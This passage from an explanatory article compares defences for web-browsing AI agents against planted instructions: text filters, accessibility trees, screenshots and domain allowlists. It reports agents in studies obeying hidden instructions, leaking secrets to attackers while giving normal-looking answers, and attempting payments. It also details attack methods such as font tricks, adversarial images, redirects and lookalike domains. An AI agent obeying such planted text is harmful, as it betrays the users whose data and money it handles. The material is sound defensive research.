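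Hidden text is also too common to be good evidence of an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Apps there routinely leave hidden markers for their own use, such as notes on the state of an automated review. Excluding these markers, 4.9 million items (3.4%) contained hidden text, almost all of it in HTML comments.

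A strict filter leaves some of the shopper's questions unanswered. If the delivery terms are behind a closed tab, the agent can't say when the kettle will arrive. The agent could click the tab to bring the terms onto the screen, and the filter would then keep them. But if the agent opens tabs, the filter would also keep an instruction planted behind one that few human visitors open.

### Pages that scroll, resize and change

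Which text is visible depends on scroll position and screen width. Khodayari and colleagues count text outside the visible window as hidden. A filter that did the same would lose every review below the first screenful, so it has to scroll through the page or exempt whatever scrolling would reveal. A menu that is open on a wide monitor may shrink to an icon on a phone, so the same page yields different text at different widths.

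A slideshow displays one caption at a time, so a single visibility check keeps only the caption showing at that moment. Pages also change when the agent clicks on them. *Prismata* (2026), a defence that removes parts of a page according to who supplied them, handles these changes by capturing and filtering the page again before every action. A visible-text filter could do the same, but it would have to repeat all its tests each time.

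A page can still change between the check and the action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) tested an attack in which the attacker could run code in the agent's session. After the agent took a screenshot of a checkout page, the attacker switched on a transparent layer that intercepted the next click. Screenshots from before and after the layer was switched on were identical, so the agent could not have seen the change.

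### Labels nobody sees

Many agents load a page in a full browser and then read its accessibility tree. Like a visible-text filter, the tree leaves out elements with display:none, but it is meant for people who can't see the page, so it includes alt text and aria-labels, the kettle page's carriers 7 and 8. It also includes off-screen text, as W3C's example shows, and generally white text, because screen readers don't depend on colour.

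Text that the browser has removed from the tree can return to it. The aria-labelledby attribute lets one element take its name from another, which may be hidden. The tree then has no entry for the hidden element but includes its words as the name of a visible one. *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023), by Igalia, a company that works on the browser's code, explains that this also applies to text inside the hidden element that the developer had marked as hidden from screen readers. Carrier 5 can therefore reach an agent through the tree.

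These labels are a normal part of the web. In 2025, WebAIM counted an average of nearly 106 ARIA attributes per home page, including 25 labels and descriptions. The average number of attributes rose to more than 133 in 2026, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026).

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked an agent that reads the tree. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, inside the research framework BrowserGym. They used an automatic search that starts with a string of text and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to produce a chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement. The attacker inserts the finished string into the page's HTML, where a transparent font or a style rule can hide it, and BrowserGym copies it into the model's prompt with the rest of the tree.

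For each of five real websites, the researchers optimised a string over 25 user requests and tested it on 200. The attack succeeded at least 83% of the time on every site. They also tried to steal login details, using copies of login pages and a pop-up that stood in for a malicious browser extension. A string optimised on eight pages made the agent give away both the username and password on 3 of 11 new pages, and at least one of them on 6.

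The attack is demanding because the search needs access to the model's internal workings. The strings failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment also didn't compare page views, so it shows that the tree can deliver planted text to an agent but not that the tree is riskier than HTML. Phones have the same gap between what the screen shows and what the tree contains. *Not an A11y* (2026) includes an attack on Android agents that puts the instruction in accessibility data with no visible counterpart.

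*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which describes an agent that relies on the tree, reports that the tree also omits visible content if the developer has marked it aria-hidden. On Amazon, the tree placed a grid of products beneath a legal disclaimer. One capture could take up to 200,000 tokens. An agent that needs the tree to find buttons could still combine it with the visibility tests and discard any name or description that doesn't match text on the screen. That would block many planted labels, but the agent would also lose the legitimate names of icon buttons, which have no visible text to match.

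### What remains on the kettle page

A full visible-text filter that returns only words from text nodes removes nine of the eleven carriers. The header, comment, structured data, meta description, alt text and aria-label (1 to 4, 7 and 8) are not displayed text. The style tests remove the hidden element and the white text (5 and 6). The filter also drops the words in the photo (11) because they are pixels.

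Invisible Unicode characters (9) survive if they sit inside a visible review, because the tests apply to the element as a whole. Normalising the Unicode and deleting invisible characters removes them, as it does after stripping. The visible review (10) remains by design, since the filter is meant to keep what a shopper would read.

Stripping with every step applied left three carriers. Rendering removes two of them, the hidden element and the white text. An agent that reads the accessibility tree loses much of this benefit, because it may receive carriers 6 to 10, and also carrier 5 if a visible element takes its name from the hidden one.

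### The cost of running a browser

A rendering agent runs code written by strangers. Browsers confine this code in a sandbox, which limits the damage if a page exploits a browser flaw, but a careless installation can turn the sandbox off. Playwright's *Docker* describes a ready-made package of the library and its browsers, and recommends against using it to visit untrusted websites. By default, the package runs the browser as root, the account with full privileges, which disables Chromium's sandbox. For crawling, Playwright advises developers to create a separate user and apply a security profile. A developer who renders pages to stop planted text but overlooks this advice has less protection against pages that exploit the browser.

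Rendering also exposes more about the visitor to the site. The site receives extra requests for images and scripts, and the page's own code can measure the window and record what the agent does. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) notes that common automation frameworks leave traces that a page's scripts can observe, partly because the frameworks insert their own scripts. A site that recognises an agent can then show it a different page. Khodayari and colleagues found that 1,583 planted instructions were missing from the live pages. The sites might have changed or treated an automated browser differently, so the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand.

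The visibility tests themselves can be quick. Lan and Kaul report an average of 0.06 milliseconds for their browser layer, although it tests very little and starts from a page the browser has already loaded. A fuller filter has more to check, since WebAIM found an average of 1,257 elements on a home page in 2025.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the page to load. Khodayari and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per page, and about 1% of the pages they tried to check repeatedly timed out. An agent that waited as long would spend ten minutes on 20 pages, whereas the sanitising in Guo and Wei's test typically added 31 milliseconds to an answer. A shorter wait can leave out reviews that load late and keep hidden text because the style sheet that hides it hasn't loaded yet.

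## The case for reading the page as a picture

A visible-text filter uses the page's style rules to infer what a person can see, so it makes mistakes when those rules don't fully describe the rendered page. An agent that reads a screenshot doesn't need this step, because its input is the rendered page itself, a grid of colour values with no comments, attributes or metadata. Text that doesn't affect the pixels can't reach the model, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate how an attacker might hide it.

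### A font that changes the words

In December 2025, the security company LayerX ran an experiment that used a custom font to make a page's appearance differ from its text. A font file contains a table that maps each character's code to a shape, called a glyph. The browser draws whichever glyph the table gives, so a font can display "a" as "k" while the DOM still contains "a".

LayerX's test page had two passages. One was harmless fan fiction about a video game, which the page's styles shrank to 1 pixel and coloured to match the background. The other looked like random letters and digits in the HTML, but the font displayed it as large, readable instructions. A visitor who followed them would have given an attacker remote access to their computer.

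LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All eleven said yes, and in many cases they encouraged the user to follow the instructions. They had read the HTML without fully rendering the page, so they received the fan fiction and a string that looked like noise. Microsoft accepted LayerX's report. Google first gave it a high priority, then closed it because the attack relied too much on tricking a person. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said it was outside the scope of their programmes for reporting security flaws.

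A visible-text filter would not have solved the problem. It would have deleted the tiny fan fiction but kept the gibberish string, which had a normal size and strong contrast. The computed style gives a font's name, size and colour, but not the shapes in the font file, so the model would have received only gibberish instead of the text the visitor saw.

LayerX's page deceives the person, but the same trick can also deceive the model. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used altered fonts to make planted instructions look like something else to human readers. With web pages, the attack made models pass on a company slogan in 46.7% of trials and a political viewpoint in 20.0%. The models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, date from 2024 and 2025. Text disguised this way passes the visibility tests, but a screenshot would contain only the words the person sees.

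LayerX reports results only for assistants that read HTML, so its experiment shows a weakness in text views but doesn't measure how much a picture helps. LayerX recommends using both, with software that extracts the text from the DOM, reads the text from the rendered page, and treats a large difference as a warning.

### What the picture removes from the kettle page

A screenshot removes nine of the eleven carriers. The browser doesn't paint headers, comments, structured data, meta descriptions, hidden elements or aria-labels (1 to 5 and 8). White letters on a white background (6) have the same pixel values as the space around them, and invisible Unicode characters (9) have no shape to paint. Alt text (7) also disappears, unless the photo fails to load and the browser shows the text instead.

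A screenshot still contains the visible review (10) and the words inside the photo (11). Switching from a visible-text filter to a screenshot removes the invisible characters but adds the words in the photo. Those words are harder to filter out, because software can delete invisible characters by their codes but must recognise words in a photo before it can judge them.

### Text too faint for people

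Unlike white text, nearly white text changes the pixels on a white page. A person may overlook the change while a program reads it easily.

Brave's security team demonstrated this in October 2025 on Perplexity's Comet browser, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe placing faint light blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question, and the planted text then directed the assistant to misuse its browser tools. Comet's code is not public, so the team could not tell whether a separate text-recognition program had read the letters. The report gives no success rate.

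The choice of colours may help explain why people missed the text. In W3C's contrast formula, blue contributes only about 7% of a colour's luminance. Letters that differ from their background mainly in blue can therefore have very low contrast for a person, even though the colour values a program receives are clearly different.

The model may also receive a different picture from the one on the screen, because software often shrinks large images before a model processes them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which the instructions became visible only after this shrinking, so a person who inspected the full-size image would not have found them.

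### Instructions in plain view

Attackers don't have to hide text if nobody is watching the agent. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents working without supervision on pages that openly displayed malicious instructions. Its 306 test cases used imitations of five services. The instructions appeared in pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and as messages on Messenger and an email service. The attacks included attempts to make agents leak private files, delete data or send messages. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded, and their verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time.

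The study covered eight agents. Two used Anthropic's computer-use software, which works from screenshots and can control the whole machine. The other six used Browser Use, which also has access to the page's elements. The table gives the attack success rate for four of them.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
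| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Browser Use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, Browser Use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The screenshot agents did much better on the three sites with pop-ups, but this is weak evidence for screenshots because the two groups faced different test cases and Anthropic's software includes its own defence against prompt injection. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to that defence. The screenshot agents also did badly on Messenger and email, where their task was to read and answer messages. A warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered some rates and raised others.

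An injected instruction was more effective when it resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. A screenshot doesn't prevent this, since it shows the model the same words a person would see. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests ran commercial models on imitation sites, so the rates don't describe the products people use today.

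### Images that steer a model without words

Reading the page as a picture also allows a kind of attack that text views don't. A vision model calculates from an image how likely each possible output is, and every pixel has a small effect on the result. An attacker with a copy of the model can work out whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would make a chosen output, such as "click item 3", more likely. The attacker then adjusts all the pixels to favour that output and repeats this many times. Each change may be too small to notice, but together they can change the agent's action. The resulting image contains no written instruction for a text filter to find.

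In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (October 2026), Han, Li and colleagues applied this method to product photos and similar pictures. They imagined a seller who controls one image on an honest site and wants the agent to choose that seller's listing. They tested the attack in a simulated shop and on pages from 13 real websites, where they replaced one picture in the test browser and left the live sites unchanged. Each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In all 2,250 tasks, the agent had chosen a different listing when the picture was unaltered.

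The agent clicked the attacker's listing in 91.9% of cases on average. The strongest earlier attack succeeded in 17.4%, partly because it always targeted the same item number, which can change when the page reloads. Han and colleagues instead prepared each image for many possible arrangements of the page. In full runs with SeeAct, one of the agents, the attack succeeded through to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of cases.

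In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) restricted the attacker to an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertisement. They used an image generator to repaint the area so that it still looked natural, then made small changes to its darkest pixels. On 163 tasks from a collection of recorded web pages, depending on which of four models it used, SeeAct described the attacker's chosen action in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases and picked the exact button in 70.2% to 97.2%. Written instructions in the same area produced the attacker's action in only 16.0% to 35.6% of cases.

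Dai and colleagues also showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their image and one with an older attack, and asked which looked malicious. Participants chose the new image in 22 of 300 comparisons. It therefore looked less suspicious than the older attacks, some of which used obvious text or pop-ups, but this does not show that people would mistake it for an ordinary advertisement.

Both studies gave the attacker full access to open models, mostly small ones, and neither tested a deployed commercial assistant. Images that Han and colleagues made for one model also worked on close relatives in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases, but on unrelated models in only 4.5% to 23.8%. The danger is therefore clearest for agents built on models that anyone can download. Keeping a model private gives some protection, although an attack that works once in five attempts could still be worthwhile for a dishonest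 seller.

Cleaning the images helped only a little. Compressing them as JPEG files reduced the success rate of Han and colleagues' attack from 91.9% to 75.2%. Strong random noise reduced it to 45.7%, but the agents then completed only 58.5% of the tasks they had managed on clean pages.

### Detecting attacks in screenshots

Visible instructions remain in a screenshot, so developers can add a detector that examines each one before the agent does. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that makes two checks and runs without a large model.

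SnapGuard's first check calculates the size of the change in brightness between each pixel and its neighbours, then takes the variance of those values over the whole image. Detailed pages have a higher variance than plain ones. Du and colleagues expected attacks to make pages unusually smooth, so SnapGuard flags any image with a variance below 4,450. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

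The second check looks for suspicious text. SnapGuard inverts the nearly white areas of the image, which makes faint letters easier to recognise, and extracts the text from both the original and the inverted version. It then searches that text for requests to click something, enter a password, open a link or ignore earlier instructions.

SnapGuard found 66% of attacks on average across eight types, but the rate varied widely. It found about 80% of the VPI-Bench attacks but only 13% of one set that altered pixels in screenshots. It raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.75 out of 1. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, scored 0.71 and took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for SnapGuard.

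The first check is also easy to defeat. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested SnapGuard with pop-ups that looked routine, such as a request to verify that the visitor is human. The button led to a malicious download, a false login page or a page that asked for permissions. With a fixed set of pop-ups, SnapGuard reduced the attack success rate against a screenshot-only agent from 92.0% to 24.3%. The researchers then used a program to revise each pop-up's wording and the page's background over up to ten rounds, guided by SnapGuard's output, and the rate rose to 78.3%. The agent ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but the rate rose because SnapGuard failed to detect more of the revised pop-ups.

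These pop-ups show a drawback of discarding the markup. The button's destination was in the HTML but not in the screenshot, so a detector given only the screenshot could not distinguish a legitimate "Continue" button from a malicious one. Software outside the model can still check the address before the browser opens it.

Training on many examples produces better detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier BrowseSafe collection from 14,719 pages to 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains a planted instruction, usually taken from a live website. The researchers trained a small model on screenshots of these pairs and compared it with four general models that had only a written prompt.

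| Detector | F1 (out of 100) | False alarms on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained BrowseSafe-Guard | 93.32 | 6.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.70 | 28.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.81 | 33.83% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.53 | 6.72% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 34.46 | 12.47% |

The four models prompted in the screenshot test were small or inexpensive, and the strongest models were not included. GPT-5.4 nano scored up to 78.43 when it received the pages as text, so a model that recognises planted instructions in text may miss them in a picture. The trained detector had an advantage because its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages. Even so, it would give an agent more than one false warning, on average, for every 20 clean pages opened. The test also left out instructions that did not appear in the screenshot, so it measures detection only for those that remain visible when the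 page is read as a picture.

### Why agents put the text back

Many agents don't rely on the picture alone, because they also have to act on what they see. An agent with only a screenshot must give the coordinates of each click, and a small error can make it click the wrong button. Han and colleagues describe a common alternative, in which the software gives the model a screenshot and a numbered list of the elements it can use. The model answers with a number, and the software clicks the matching element. The list may come from the DOM or the accessibility tree.

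The list also brings back text that the picture had removed. In the tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, each entry had a number, a role and a label. On the kettle page, a list like this can return the aria-label (8), and the alt text (7) if the photo is a link. The full accessibility tree can return carriers 5 to 10. An agent that receives both the tree and a screenshot may therefore be exposed to carriers 5 to 11, more than it would be with either alone.

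A developer can keep the precise clicks without the extra text by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot and leaving the text labels out of the model's input. The model then has to recognise each button from its appearance, and it is again exposed only to carriers 10 and 11.

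## The case for filtering by domain

Stripping, visible-text filters and screenshots all let the planted review on the kettle page reach the model. A domain filter that forbids the shop's address stops the agent's software from requesting the page, so the model receives none of the eleven carriers.

The filter is also ordinary code that allows or refuses each request by comparing its address with a list. It doesn't interpret the page, so no wording on the page can change the result. For this reason, Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, argues that developers should not leave security decisions to the language model. If an agent copies customer records into Salesforce, the software should let it reach only the customer database and Salesforce. A planted instruction might still mislead the model, but the software would refuse a request to any other site. Vardanyan considers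 even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for agents with access to email or bank accounts.

### Limiting what the agent reads and where it sends data

Developers can use domain rules to limit what the agent reads, which keeps malicious text away from the model. Domain rules can also limit where the agent sends data, so that private data doesn't reach an attacker even if the model has read malicious text and followed the instructions in it.

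Outgoing requests need their own limit because opening a page also sends information. A request contains the page's full address, which can include extra data after the site's name, and websites commonly log these addresses, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). If a planted instruction makes the agent add the shopper's email address to a link to the attacker's site and open it, the attacker can read the email address in the server's log, even if the page is blank. Legitimate links can reveal information too. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, opening a link to a car search service reveals to the service that the user lives in London.

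An agent can be allowed to read more sites than it can enter data into. An agent comparing kettles, for example, may need to read dozens of sites but type the shopper's details into only one. However, each visit sends the site a URL, which can itself carry private data, so an agent that reads many sites also needs a rule about what its URLs may contain.

### Kinds of rule

| Rule | What the agent may open | What can still get through |
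|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Any site not on the list | Malicious sites that nobody has reported |
| Category block | Any site outside forbidden subjects, such as gambling | Malicious sites in permitted subjects |
| Reputation score | Sites whose record is good enough | Established sites that an attacker has taken over |
| Allowlist | Only sites on the list | Text that outsiders post on listed sites |
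| Known-address rule | Addresses from the user, a search or an earlier page | Malicious pages that appear in search results |
| Task-specific set | Sites relevant to the current request | Text that outsiders post on relevant sites |

A reputation score usually combines a domain's age from registration records, its popularity in public rankings, and any past reports of fraud or malware. The developer then chooses the lowest acceptable score.

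Blocklists work best when malicious sites stay online and security companies share what they find. There is some evidence for both conditions. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the pages on which they had found planted instructions. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained planted instructions at that time. A fake running blog that tries to make agents buy shoes appears in two separate reports, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* and Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering, as does Zscaler, so both companies have an interest in showing that such sites are a threat.

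### What Anthropic and OpenAI apply

Anthropic's web fetch tool accepts an allowlist or a blocklist, but not both in the same request. An entry can cover a whole site or one section of it, such as its blog.

Whatever domains the developer lists, the tool also lets Claude fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. Claude therefore can't add the shopper's email address to a link and open it, but it can still open a malicious page that a search has returned. Anthropic also offers a setting that excludes addresses found only in the output of the developer's own tools, such as a program that reads incoming email. Anthropic warns that some risk remains even with these rules, and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

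OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites because it thought this would be too limiting for users, according to *OpenAI explains how its AI agents avoid malicious links* (2026), a news article first published by Mashable. gend.co's *AI agent link safety* summarises two further objections: trusted sites can redirect visitors or embed content from elsewhere, and people learn to ignore frequent warnings.

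OpenAI instead checks the whole address against an index of public web addresses, which it builds without using any user's data. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the user sees a warning. An address that contains the shopper's email would normally be missing from the index, because no one would have published it. The agent can therefore open a page on an obscure site automatically if its address is in the index, while a suspicious address can trigger a warning even on a famous site.

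The check is part of a mechanism called Safe Url, which looks for requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that when it finds one, the software either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool.

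Safe Url limits how data can leave, but the agent will still open a page in the public index without a warning, even if the page contains planted instructions. Some data can also still leak, as the security blog Embrace The Red notes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The warnings also burden honest sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them, because ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

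### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Browsers normally prevent a script from one origin (roughly, a website's full host name and connection type) from reading another origin's data. An agent can break this separation, because it may read the user's email in one tab and type into a stranger's form in another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which Google designed to restore the separation for each task that the Gemini agent in Chrome performs.

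1. The model that plans the task proposes an origin it wants to use.
2. A separate gating function, which does not see untrusted web content, decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's request.
3. If it is relevant, the gating function makes it either read-only or read-writable. The agent can read both kinds but can click and type only on read-writable origins.
4. Chrome withholds the content of all other origins from the model.

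Suppose a user asks the agent to find the best-reviewed kettle and put it in the basket at a particular shop. A consumer magazine's site would be read-only, and the shop's site would be read-writable. The user's email would be in neither set, so an instruction planted in a review could not make the agent open the user's email. The agent could send what it had read only to the shop. If the magazine used an iframe, which displays one site's content inside another's page, to load an advertisement from another company's origin, the model wouldn't see the advertisement.

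Chrome applies further checks to navigation. A model reviews each move to a new origin, including moves that a page starts itself. Fixed code blocks any address the agent's model has written unless it is a known public one. Chrome must also ask the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services.

Deciding whether a site is relevant takes judgement, so this design relies on more than fixed code. The gating function doesn't read the page, but it receives proposals from a planning model that has, so an attacker might get the planning model to propose a site that sounds relevant. Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable origins. As Parker described it in December 2025, that version limited where the agent could act but not yet what it could read. Parker gives no attack success rates for either version.

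### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an allowlist stops data from leaving. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's input, which also contained made-up secrets. The page contained an instruction to send a secret to the attacker's server.

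The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether it was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. This gave 16 set-ups, each run 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal, so a user who read only that answer would have noticed nothing.

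Lan and colleagues then compared defences on one set-up, with an instruction in the page's body for the agent to send the secret in one piece. Without a defence, every attack on this set-up succeeded.

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids obeying web content | 66.7% |
| Tags and system prompt together | 56.7% |
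| Domain allowlist | 0% |

With the allowlist in place, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every attempt. The protection therefore didn't depend on the model's judgement. Filters that look for secrets inside requests can miss a secret that is sent in pieces. When the agent split the secret this way, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. An allowlist blocks requests by domain, whatever they contain, so splitting the secret doesn't get around it.

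The 88.1% rate is not an estimate for current products. The model was small, the secrets were in plain view in its input, and the system prompt in the main experiment contained little beyond instructions for using the tools. The allowlist result should carry over better to other models, because the filter would make the same decision whichever model sent the request. But the test was easy for the allowlist, because it required an exact match with one of four domains and the attacker's domain was clearly not among them. Lan and colleagues did not test an attacker who receives the data through an approved site.

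### Where planted instructions occur on the web

Data from Khodayari and colleagues give some support to limiting reading to popular sites. They compared the sites in their data with Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. Planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains. The rate rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, with a concentration between 100,000 and 1 million. Rates also varied by subject. They were higher for shopping, job listings, web hosting and phone services, even among some highly ranked sites, and lower for banking and air travel.

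The researchers also worked out who had planted the 12,075 instructions they found in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

| Who supplied the text | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Someone whose content the site hosts, such as a job advertiser | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| A user who posted a comment or similar text | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

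A host is a single named address such as www.example.com, and one site can have several. If a site's operator planted the instruction, refusing the site blocks both the threat and its source, so the 80.6% figure supports domain filtering. However, 5,408 of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which seldom reach a model. Without them, the operators' share falls to about 65%, and the share in hosted content rises to about 32%.

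Many operators were also defending their sites. Across the whole collection, 4,093 instructions were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to reveal automated visitors. A filter that excludes every site with a planted instruction would exclude some honest publishers who don't want AI systems to copy their work.

The hosted content is harder to avoid. Its 2,124 instructions came from only 25 hosts, including sites with job advertisements and marketplace listings. A domain filter can only block such a site entirely, which also blocks every honest advertisement or listing on it.

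### Planted text on approved sites

In August 2025, Brave's security team planted instructions for the Comet browser on Reddit, where anyone can post. Reddit is old and popular, so it would almost certainly have passed a check based on reputation scores. An allowlist that included both Reddit and the user's email, where Comet went to fetch one-time passwords, would also have permitted every site involved.

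A task-specific set of allowed sites would have been more likely to stop this attack. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't require access to email, so a gating function should have refused that access. The protection weakens if the task needs both sites, for example when a user asks the agent to email the best advice from a discussion to a friend. If an egress limit lets the agent post on Reddit, the agent can also leak private data there, since an attacker can read public posts.

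The kettle page has the same weakness. The operator of an honest shop on the allowlist won't plant an injection, but the shop's customers still can, through carriers 9, 10 and 11. An allowlist therefore reduces the number of people who can attack the agent, but the pages it permits can still contain injections unless other software hides the parts that outsiders wrote. Outsiders can also place text on a reputable site through advertisements. Parker says that Google's automated tests prioritise attacks through advertisements and social media posts.

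Approved payment services can also carry out an attacker's request. Unit 42 found planted instructions that directed agents to pages on Stripe and PayPal, including an attempt to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Both services are legitimate, and a shopping agent may need them. Their domain names don't show who will receive the money, so a domain filter can't tell an honest payment from a fraudulent one. A spending limit or a request for the user's approval could still stop the payment.

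### Redirects, subdomains and lookalike names

A filter can also approve an address that leads to a different site. Some sites have an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to any address named in the link. The link begins with the trusted site's name, so a filter that checks only the first address will approve it. An attacker can then use the redirect to send the agent to a malicious page or to collect data. To prevent this, the software has to stop at each redirect and check the next address before requesting it. Lan and colleagues recommend combining an allowlist with this kind of analysis.

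A subdomain is the part of a name before the main domain, such as "help" in help.example.com. A company may stop using an outside service but leave a subdomain pointing to it. In a subdomain takeover, an attacker claims the abandoned space at that service and publishes pages at the company's subdomain. An allowlist that accepts every subdomain of an approved domain would approve those pages. In the tool description that covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that an entry for a domain automatically includes its subdomains. The allowlist in the Silent Egress experiment did not include subdomains automatically. Exact matching is safer, but the developer has to find and list every subdomain the agent needs.

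Shared hosting makes broad entries even riskier. Unit 42 found malicious instructions on two subdomains of pages.dev, where anyone can publish a site. Allowlisting pages.dev would approve all of those sites, and blocklisting it would also remove the legitimate ones. Filtering by domain ending doesn't work well either. One filter in the Silent Egress experiment blocked little-known endings such as .xyz and .top, but 73.2% of the addresses with planted instructions in Unit 42's data used .com.

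Anthropic warns of homograph attacks, in which an address imitates an approved one by replacing a letter with a similar one from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". Software that compares the characters exactly will refuse the imitation if the list of approved domains contains the real name. This check can still fail if a developer copies the false name into the list, or if two programs convert unusual characters differently. Anthropic recommends using only basic Latin characters in the list where possible and testing it with lookalike names.

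### Search manipulation, new sites and cloaking

An agent that opens only addresses from a search engine is still at risk if attackers can influence the results. Zscaler's 2026 report describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when developers or their agents searched for help with the library. The operator also used hidden text and structured data on the page to tell agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error.

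Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in an isolated environment without real money. It tested the site on the agent with 26 language models, and four paid: two of Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and two of Meta's (the 90B vision version of Llama 3.2 and the 70B version of Llama 3.3). The other 22 avoided the fraud without a domain filter. An allowlist of official documentation sites would have protected all 26, because the agent would not have opened the page. A known-address rule would not have helped, since the page's address came from a search.

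A blocklist would have worked only after someone had reported the site, and attackers can replace a blocked domain cheaply. Zscaler traced the fraud to a GitHub account whose ten repositories linked to similar fake sites, each with its own domain, so an agent could find the links on a well-known and generally trusted site. Filtering by reputation score might catch such domains if a missing record lowers the score, but it would then also block a shop that opened last week.

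Zscaler's second case involved a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy's address combined the name DeBank with the ending .auction, and hidden text described it as the official site. Zscaler asked the same number of models as in the first case which addresses they trusted. None accepted the copy when they also received the real site's content. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the models received it with other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when they received only the copy. An allowlist containing debank.com would have blocked the copy in all three situations, but someone would first have had to identify the real address.

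Cloaking weakens any rule that relies on an earlier inspection of a site. The operator can serve a harmless page to search engines and security scanners, and show the planted instruction only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues say their survey would miss such pages because Common Crawl's crawler would receive the harmless version. A reputation service that uses a similar crawler could give the site a good score for the same reason. An allowlist is less exposed because it depends only on the operator being trustworthy, but a site that later changes hands can stay on the list. Checking the page when the agent opens it avoids part of this problem. Chrome's agent runs a classifier on every page it sees, so the check covers the version the agent received, although Parker says the classifier can't catch everything.

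### The loss of less popular sites

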